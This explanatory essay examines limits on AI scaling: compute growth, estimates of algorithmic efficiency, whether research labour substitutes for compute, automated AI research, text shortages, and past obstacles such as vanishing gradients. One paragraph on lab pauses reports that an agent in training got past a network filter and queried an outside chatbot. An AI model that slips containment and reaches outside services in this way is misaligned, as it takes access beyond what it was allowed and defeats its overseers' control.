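The lower threshold matters for Epoch's forecast because a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is ten times larger than the one at which H100s start to lose efficiency. With that hardware, the run would need more chips and power than a simple extrapolation suggests. Newer Nvidia systems have already moved towards the third row of the table by linking 72 GPUs at high speed instead of eight. The higher threshold is less urgent because cost would stop developers first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

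These calculations cover pretraining. RL has a different delay, because a model has to finish an attempt before the program can score it. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens takes nearly three hours. A laboratory that waited for each round to finish before starting the next could fit fewer than 800 rounds into three months, however many chips it had. Laboratories can overlap the rounds, but then the model makes some attempts with outdated weights. If training moves towards projects that take weeks, this delay could become a serious problem well before the one that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe.

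### Total compute and the largest run

The industry's total computing power can grow without the largest training run getting bigger. Epoch found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the better model, largely because OpenAI put more of its effort into the training that follows pretraining. A forecaster would have missed this improvement by judging progress by the largest run, and would have overestimated the size of OpenAI's run by looking only at the number of chips sold.

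Much of the world's AI compute isn't available to frontier laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, and they must divide that share among training, smaller experiments and serving customers. Their share is probably growing, since Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

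One site already has enough hardware to keep the largest training runs on Epoch's trend. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. On the fourfold trend, the largest run would use roughly 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 could complete that run in about six weeks if it were used for nothing else.

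Staying on the trend will get harder. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, but the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. The plans Epoch listed in June 2026 imply that it will double only about every ten months, reaching 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028. The list may be missing some sites, since companies can now build a working data centre on empty land in under two years. Developers can also train a model across several sites.

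The largest runs are growing fourfold a year while total compute grows 2.5-fold, and this difference is harder to overcome. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of the world's compute would have to rise by 60% a year. The three laboratories could at most quadruple their share, from about a quarter to all of it, which would cover the difference for about three years. They could also put more of their own compute into a single run, or let runs last longer, but their customers and experiments need chips too. So the largest runs will probably have to grow more slowly by about the end of the decade, even if there are no problems with power or memory.

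Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This fits his argument that RL becomes expensive to scale once it uses about as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch's reply that better algorithms could raise the returns applies here too. Ord expects the same growth in compute to produce less improvement, so figures for chips and data centres, which don't yet show a slowdown, wouldn't show one even if he is right about the cause.

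Laboratories can also leave hardware unused on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI paused RL training of models meant for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned RL run until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training more widely in September after an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. In each case the laboratory was waiting for better ways to contain and monitor its models, which more chips can't provide. These pauses were short compared with the years it takes to build a power line, but they may become longer or more frequent as models get more capable, and a company still has to pay for idle data centres.

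## Whether better algorithms can replace compute

If the largest training runs have to grow more slowly by the end of the decade, laboratories could still make progress by getting more out of each FLOP. They have been doing so for years, but compute was growing quickly during that time, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition. It found that matching AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took one forty-fourth as much compute by 2019. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

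Whether better algorithms can replace compute depends on the result you are trying to reach. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that if the target is easy, better algorithms look unimportant, because older methods could have reached it with somewhat more compute. If the target is hard, older methods might have needed almost unlimited compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

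*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given pretraining result fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the 2025 study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated a sixfold fall a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method. For each of twelve levels of capability, he picked the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

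Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed these estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own guess was tenfold a year, counting every stage of training.

| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
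| *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* | Language models, mostly pretraining | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Language models, all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Scher's range goes with his overall guess of a 20-fold gain for the following year. Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold and a sixtyfold annual gain to 216,000-fold.

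### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how fast other developers catch up. Once a leading model has reached some level, followers know it can be done, and they can train a smaller model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute, not counting the compute spent on the larger model itself. A laboratory trying to build the first AGI has no better model to copy, so it can't expect to progress at the catch-up rate.

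The studies also cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, while Scher included the stages that follow it. Commenters on Scher's post objected that this makes recent models look more compute-efficient than they are. Developers increasingly train with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

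The data are also weak. Scher's rates for individual levels of capability range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some of his lines pass through only two or three models. Ho and colleagues' statistical approach assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating.

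Ho also finds the fast estimates hard to reconcile with the models' designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, yet their algorithms look fairly similar. He suggests two explanations. The first is that developers have switched from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, in which case much "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data. The second is that a few changes in method become more valuable as models get larger.

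### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate gains, because some improvements do the same job. Even after adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, the total was under 100, compared with Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 22,000 for the same period.

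To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The transformer's loss fell more steeply, meaning it had a larger exponent α. When two methods have different exponents, the advantage of the better one grows with scale. If they perform equally at some compute C₀, then

efficiency gain at compute C = (C / C₀)^(α_new/α_old − 1)

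If the new method's exponent is one and a half times the old method's, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the new method ten times as efficient as the old one.

In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to a typical large run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives a factor of 352. Laboratories had also been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this, which also matters more at larger scales, reduced the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6, and multiplying the three factors gives a total of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain, measured in doublings. A developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of perhaps 20 from the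 same decade of research, less than the gain from Moore's law.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. For example, the efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate against that baseline is zero. The 63% rise requires no new inventions, and efficiency would stop rising if training runs stopped growing.

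The experiments were small: the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM curve has to be extrapolated about 100,000 times beyond the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues tested it. They also had little guidance on how to tune LSTMs, and a better-tuned one might scale better. Ho and colleagues had looked for changing exponents in their historical data and found the effect negligible. But newer models in that data also used more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, so a controlled comparison is better evidence on this point even at small scale. Changing exponents can't explain all of the progress, though. As Ho notes, models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily.

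### Discoveries that need large experiments

If a method helps only large models, researchers may not notice it in small ones. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would plausibly have been a waste of time, and a researcher who tried it might have dropped the idea. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable methods might even make small models worse. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Either way, a laboratory has to use a lot of compute to find out whether a method works in large models.

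AI systems doing research on a fixed supply of chips would face the same problem. James Tillman and Tom Davidson, researchers at the nonprofit Forethought, discuss it in the November 2026 podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*. They give the transformer and mixtures of experts as examples of methods that pay off only at large scale. Mixtures of experts are a debatable example, since Gundlach and colleagues treat them as doubling efficiency by the same factor at every scale. The transformer isn't a perfect example either, because it beat the LSTM nearly eightfold even in the easier of the two small comparisons. A careful researcher could have spotted that advantage without a frontier-sized run.

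Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academics with few chips already do. This is possible, but nobody knows how much improvement remains to be found.

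### Substitutes and complements

Whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists describe this with a production function. With equal weights on compute K and research labour L, one standard form is

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and taxi drivers. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

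Suppose compute stays at 1 while research labour rises from 1 to 100. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005) ≈ 2. If σ = 2, then ρ = ½ and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30.

| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

In the first case output can never pass 2, even with a billion researchers.

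Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, which implies

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If the price of compute halves relative to wages and σ is 2.58, a company will use about six times as much compute per employee, so it will spend about three times as much on compute relative to wages.

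That 2.58 is their first estimate. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another.

For their second estimate, they counted experiments instead of FLOP. They reasoned that a laboratory learns most from experiments close to the size of its best models. Those models were growing quickly, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when the price rises for something they can't replace. This gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

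So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what one assumes researchers need compute for. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version. But if that version were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and instead it reversed it. The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements.

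The second version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but a change in it over time could badly distort the estimate. Epoch estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

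Better researchers might also learn more from each small experiment. If AI systems became very good at predicting large runs from small ones, the same chips could run more useful experiments, and the second version would be less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better evidence cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

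### AI systems doing AI research

A laboratory can't hire a hundred times as many good researchers, but it might be able to run that many copies of an AI system. Better AI would then do more research, which would produce still better AI. If progress kept speeding up this way without more chips or staff, researchers would call it a software intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues collect some measurements that laboratories have published of how much AI already helps them. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In a test of research decisions, that model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research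 compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster the companies make discoveries. An increase in the amount of code can simply mean that the code is longer. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses its agents, and we can't tell from it how small the share was at the start.

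Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure anyway, as a generous estimate, to check whether the loop already sustains itself. Their condition is

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the first term to 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third to 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The condition then holds if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Reaching the 15% threshold would have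 required a roughly tenfold rise.

They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. This depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. The threshold rises to about 23% at the 2.1-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues calculate. It falls to about 7% at Ho's tenfold guess, and the reported 9% would then be enough. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold lately, which raises the threshold.

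Watching agents do the research would give better evidence. METR had them try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, and compared what they spent with what human contributors would have cost. The agents found speedups cheaply at first, then more or less stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding speedups for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain. The test covers one heavily studied problem, but it suggests that agents find the easy improvements and then get stuck.

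AI could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it cut that stage's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven spurts of progress like this, with the fastest where results are easy to check. They also think AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work, in which case AI research would accelerate well before AGI arrived.

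Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more open to an explosion. Most models treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks it still couldn't do would limit progress, while learning new tasks without gains in efficiency would spread the same chips across more and more tasks.

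Tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on research output, however much AI labour is available. Using recent trends, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research produces about 3.45 doublings of that ceiling, but only about 1.07 doublings of the work AI does per chip. If either number is below 1, there is no explosion. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model includes the compute that runs the AI researchers, but not the compute they need for experiments and for training new models. If that compute is hard to replace, 49% is too high.

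Researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories were. In 10 interviews, researchers said that limited compute would give companies a reason to keep their best research models to themselves, because chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. The sample was small, and Field and colleagues recruited part of it from people who had published on the subject.

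### Whether real-world data would slow the process

Even if automated researchers had enough chips, they might not have enough data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents this argument from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI. Running a laboratory requires many skills that people learn on the job, such as choosing experiments, coordinating research teams and keeping an enormous computing cluster working. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet.

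Companies could collect the data, but not quickly. Reed imagines every employee at the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks it would take months to gather enough data to begin, the first attempt at training on it would fail, and many such small delays would add several years to the process. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing the new paradigms they would need to avoid this problem.

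Peter McIntyre, whose company builds RL environments for frontier labs, already sees a shortage of experts. Building an environment that trains models to resist malicious instructions requires people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire. Using AI to generate the missing data is circular, because a model that doesn't understand a messy workplace can't simulate one accurately.

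In *Data Bottlenecks Won't Stop an Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson argues that a shortage of data won't keep AI from rapidly improving itself. According to Transformer, he thinks AI research is the easiest field to automate first, because much of the work is code that a computer can check and the experts are in the same building. Automated researchers could then look for a learning method as sample-efficient as a person's, which he reasons must be possible because people have one. A system with that method could learn law or medicine mostly from digital material and would need only a little real-world experience to confirm that its skills carried over. He also expects companies to pay for any data still missing. They already spend billions of dollars a year on data, but much less than they spend on compute.

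The two men disagree mainly about the order of events. If automated researchers can find the better learning method using only what today's laboratories know, Reed's missing data matters much less. But if they first need good research judgment, and judgment takes experience, they can't find the method without the experience it was supposed to reduce their need for. People learn efficiently, which shows that such a method exists but not how long it would take to find.

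Even a very efficient learner would have to wait for some results, such as whether a new business succeeds. Thousands of copies of an AI system could try different approaches at once and share what they learned, so they would need fewer years than a person. But they couldn't get the results of a five-year project in a month.

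## What became of earlier obstacles

People who expect AGI soon often point out that critics have announced the end of progress in AI many times, and that progress continued. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this argument through an invented character, the Believer, who debates a Skeptic. The Believer says GPT-4 overcame the objections that sceptics of neural networks had put on record. For example, the psychologist Steven Pinker listed failures of common sense in ChatGPT, and GPT-4 fixed them a month later. The Believer adds that if such models had a hard limit, it should have shown up before they could reason at all.

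The strength of the argument depends on how each obstacle was removed. If adding chips was enough, the record supports the view that the remaining work is scaling, but if an obstacle required a new idea, the next one may too, and a laboratory can't buy ideas as it buys chips. In some cases developers did not remove the obstacle and instead pursued a different target.

### Deep networks that would not learn

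In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks were very limited, and they doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Enthusiasm cooled for over a decade, as Gary Marcus recounts in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could learn through backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how each weight should change. But backpropagation worked badly in networks with many layers.

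Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back towards the input. At each layer it multiplies the correction by the slope of the function that turns a neuron's input into its output. Most networks used the sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with slope σ(x) × (1 − σ(x))

The slope is steepest at x = 0, where it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Leaving the weights aside, ten layers therefore shrink the correction to at most

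0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095,

or about one in a million. The last layers learned while the first ones hardly changed. Larger weights could offset the shrinkage, but they could also make the correction explode, and they pushed neurons towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this in his 1991 student thesis, and it became known as the vanishing gradient problem. Many researchers preferred support vector machines, a method that was easier to train and to analyse.

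In 2006 Hinton's group got around the problem by training the layers one at a time before training them together. A simpler remedy, the rectified linear unit, soon replaced this. It outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for any active neuron, and the slopes across ten layers of active neurons multiply to 1 instead of a millionth. Researchers also found better starting values for the weights. In 2015 a team at Microsoft added residual connections, in which each block of layers outputs x + f(x). The slope is then 1 plus the slope of f, so the correction passes through the block even if f contributes almost nothing. This let the team train a network with 152 layers.

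Hardware and data mattered as well. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group began publishing in 2009, gave researchers more than a million labelled photographs for an annual contest. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer network with 60 million weights, won the contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built it with rectified linear units and trained it for five or six days on two gaming GPUs.

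It's hard to tell how much each ingredient contributed. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained fairly deep networks to read handwritten digits with ordinary backpropagation, using a GPU and many artificially distorted copies of the digits. For that task, hardware and extra data were enough. AlexNet needed all three ingredients. The obstacle had lasted about 20 years after Hochreiter diagnosed it, although the rectified linear unit is simple enough that someone could have tried it right away.

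### Reading one word at a time

For text, the leading method was the recurrent network, which reads words in order and updates an internal summary after each one. The vanishing gradient problem reappeared here because a correction had to pass back through every word. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM, whose memory cell changes mainly by addition, so corrections survive for longer. This helped a great deal, but the network still had to finish each word before starting the next, so it couldn't use much of a GPU's capacity to do thousands of calculations at once on a single document.

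The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017, dropped the running summary. It processes each token by drawing directly on the others through a mechanism called attention, which translation researchers had added to recurrent networks three years earlier. The text is already known during training, so the program can calculate the predictions for every position at once.

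A new idea, the transformer, removed this obstacle, but its main advantage was that it suited the hardware. In the small comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues described above, it needed 8 to 29 times less compute than the LSTM. But a transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so 1,000 tokens require about 500,000 comparisons and 100,000 tokens require about 5 billion. The sequential step also remains in deployment, where a transformer still writes its answer one token at a time.

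Patel's Skeptic saw this case as a reason for pessimism. Going from LSTMs to transformers took 20 years, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and he thought making up for a shortage of data would take a bigger jump.

### Models too large for one chip

By the late 2010s researchers wanted models that didn't fit into a GPU's memory. Storing the weights is only part of the problem. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its correction, and twelve for a more precise copy and running averages. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needed

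175 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes,

while the largest version of the V100, the Nvidia GPU of the time, held 32 gigabytes. At least 88 of them were necessary just to hold the numbers.

Giving every chip a full copy of the model and a different batch of text doesn't help, because the copy is what doesn't fit. Engineers therefore split the model in several ways. Tensor parallelism divides each matrix multiplication among chips. Pipeline parallelism puts the first layers on one group of chips and later layers on others, like stations on an assembly line. With p stations and a batch cut into m pieces, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

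idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight stations and an undivided batch, the stations are idle 7/8 of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces this to 7/39, or about 18%. A third technique, sharding, spreads the weights and running averages over many chips, and each chip fetches what it needs shortly before using it.

These engineering ideas, helped by faster links between chips, took only a few years and required no new discoveries about learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from an institute in Abu Dhabi, shows how routine the result has become. The weights of its largest model take up 758 gigabytes, and at 16 bytes per parameter the model would need about 6 terabytes of memory during training.

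### Running out of text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and well-filtered web pages, before 2026. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050. In 2024 they revised the forecast, predicting that models would use up all public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

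They assumed the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so a training run with compute C needs a number of tokens D given by

D = √(20 × C / 6).

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, roughly all the usable text on the indexed web. Developers would reach that limit sooner if they trained smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, as many do because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using five times as many tokens per parameter would bring the limit forward by a year.

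The 2022 forecast for high-quality text came true in a sense, but without the expected effect. Its central estimate of the stock was 9 trillion words, or about 12 trillion tokens. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. Developers had found ways to get more out of the same text, such as filtering it better and using it several times. Fortune (2024) reported that this was one reason the revised forecast gave a later date.

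*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found in experiments that repeating training text helps, with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the earlier paper as showing that four passes over a text are almost as good as new text, that worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and that gains end at about 40. Because the text needed grows with the square root of compute, four passes allow 16 times the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that postpones the shortage of text by two years.

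More compute can't extend this indefinitely. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With too many repetitions, the models began to memorise the text and their predictions on new text got worse. Larger models hardly helped, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training, reduces this overfitting by about 70%. Better methods can therefore raise the limit, but the same study finds that beyond some point further repetition makes the model worse.

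Synthetic data has made a bigger difference. The K2-Horizon developers used 22 trillion pretraining tokens for four of the models and generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the project. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 17-trillion-token training run that drew on a collection with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rephrasing web pages, so much of the synthetic text repeats information from the original pages. Rephrasing can give a model a second chance to learn a theorem, for example by presenting it in a dialogue as well as a textbook passage, but it doesn't add other theorems to the training data.

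Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training five to tenfold at scale, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. This is compatible with K2-Horizon's results, because a developer can use a lot of synthetic text even if it is worth less than the same amount of fresh human writing. Synthetic data works better after pretraining, and best where a program can check it, because a valid proof or working code is useful training material whether a person or a model wrote it.

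The other sources that Villalobos and colleagues considered look less promising. Private messages and closed social networks might add a couple of quadrillion tokens, but using them would gravely violate privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

At the end of 2026, the limited supply of text hasn't stopped progress, but nobody has removed the limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI wrote more than half of newly published online content in early 2025, so human-written text may be growing even more slowly. Developers have avoided the limit partly by expanding their datasets more slowly. Datasets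 had been growing by more than 50% a year, which would have taken Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens to about 35 trillion by 2026, well above the 22 trillion of K2-Horizon. Frontier laboratories no longer publish their figures, so theirs may be larger. Much of the extra compute went into RL, which needs tasks more than text, so the shortage of text has partly become the shortage of good practice tasks described in an earlier section.

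### The disappointing models of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Employees blamed a lack of good data, and said that synthetic data was making the new model resemble older ones. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, by then at his own company, said the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Its direct quotation from him was vaguer: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." OpenAI released Orion three months later as GPT-4.5.

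Part of the disappointment was predictable because the increase in training compute was smaller than before. GPT-4 probably used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, while Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. With the illustrative exponent of 0.15 used earlier, a 70-fold increase removes 47% of the reducible error and a tenfold increase removes 29%. The smaller improvement was therefore not evidence that scaling laws had failed, but it did show that further 70-fold increases would be extremely expensive.

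The method that allowed progress to continue, using RL to train reasoning models, was already public. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first such model, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics contest on its first attempt, while GPT-4o solved 12%. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had seen a similar effect in poker, where 20 seconds of computation per hand improved a program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

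Neither RL nor letting a program think for longer was a new idea. OpenAI made them work by applying them to a language model that could already get some answers right, so the solution depended partly on earlier pretraining. But the company was now scaling RL and thinking time instead of pretraining, which remained as expensive as before. Reasoning also made each answer more expensive. OpenAI charged six times as much per token for the o1 preview as for GPT-4o, and o1 wrote many more tokens.

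This episode also supports the Believer on a point about evidence. In December 2023, the Skeptic could say that nobody had shown RL increasing a model's underlying abilities. Patel reported at the time that almost all the researchers he spoke to at big laboratories were confident they could make self-generated training data work, but couldn't tell him how. Nine months later, o1 showed that they had good reason to be confident, at least for problems with checkable answers.

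### Marcus's wall, claim by claim

Marcus's 2022 essay is the best-known forecast that deep learning was about to stall. It makes many separate claims, and some have held up much better than others, but people usually treat the whole essay as either a blunder or a prophecy.

| Claim in March 2022 | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | GPT-4 came out a year later, and the best models have kept improving since | Wrong about the timing |
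| Scaling laws measure word prediction, not understanding | Researchers still can't derive abilities from the loss | Right |
| Scaling falters on reasoning and common sense | Models improved enormously, with RL as well as scale | Wrong about neural networks, arguably right about scale alone |
| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | Accuracy rose, but models still invent facts | Partly right |
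| Deep learning struggles even with arithmetic | Models solve contest mathematics and write formal proofs, and often use code for long calculations | Wrong as a limit |
| Not one radiologist has lost a job to AI, despite Hinton's forecast | Hospitals still train and employ radiologists | Right |
| Scaling may not produce safe driverless cars | Services operate in some cities, years late | Right about the difficulty |
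| A symbolic program's 3-to-1 win at the game NetHack shows that neural networks stumble on novelty | Models have since mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 | Right about the contest, but the lesson has weakened |
| Hybrids of neural networks and symbols are the best way forward | Models call calculators, run code and use proof checkers, but their core is still a neural network | Depends on what counts as a hybrid |
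| Deep learning systems are black boxes | Developers still can't fully explain a model's decisions | Mostly right |

The radiology claim belongs here because Marcus was answering a prediction by the other side. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. In 2025 he told The New York Times that he had been wrong about the timing.

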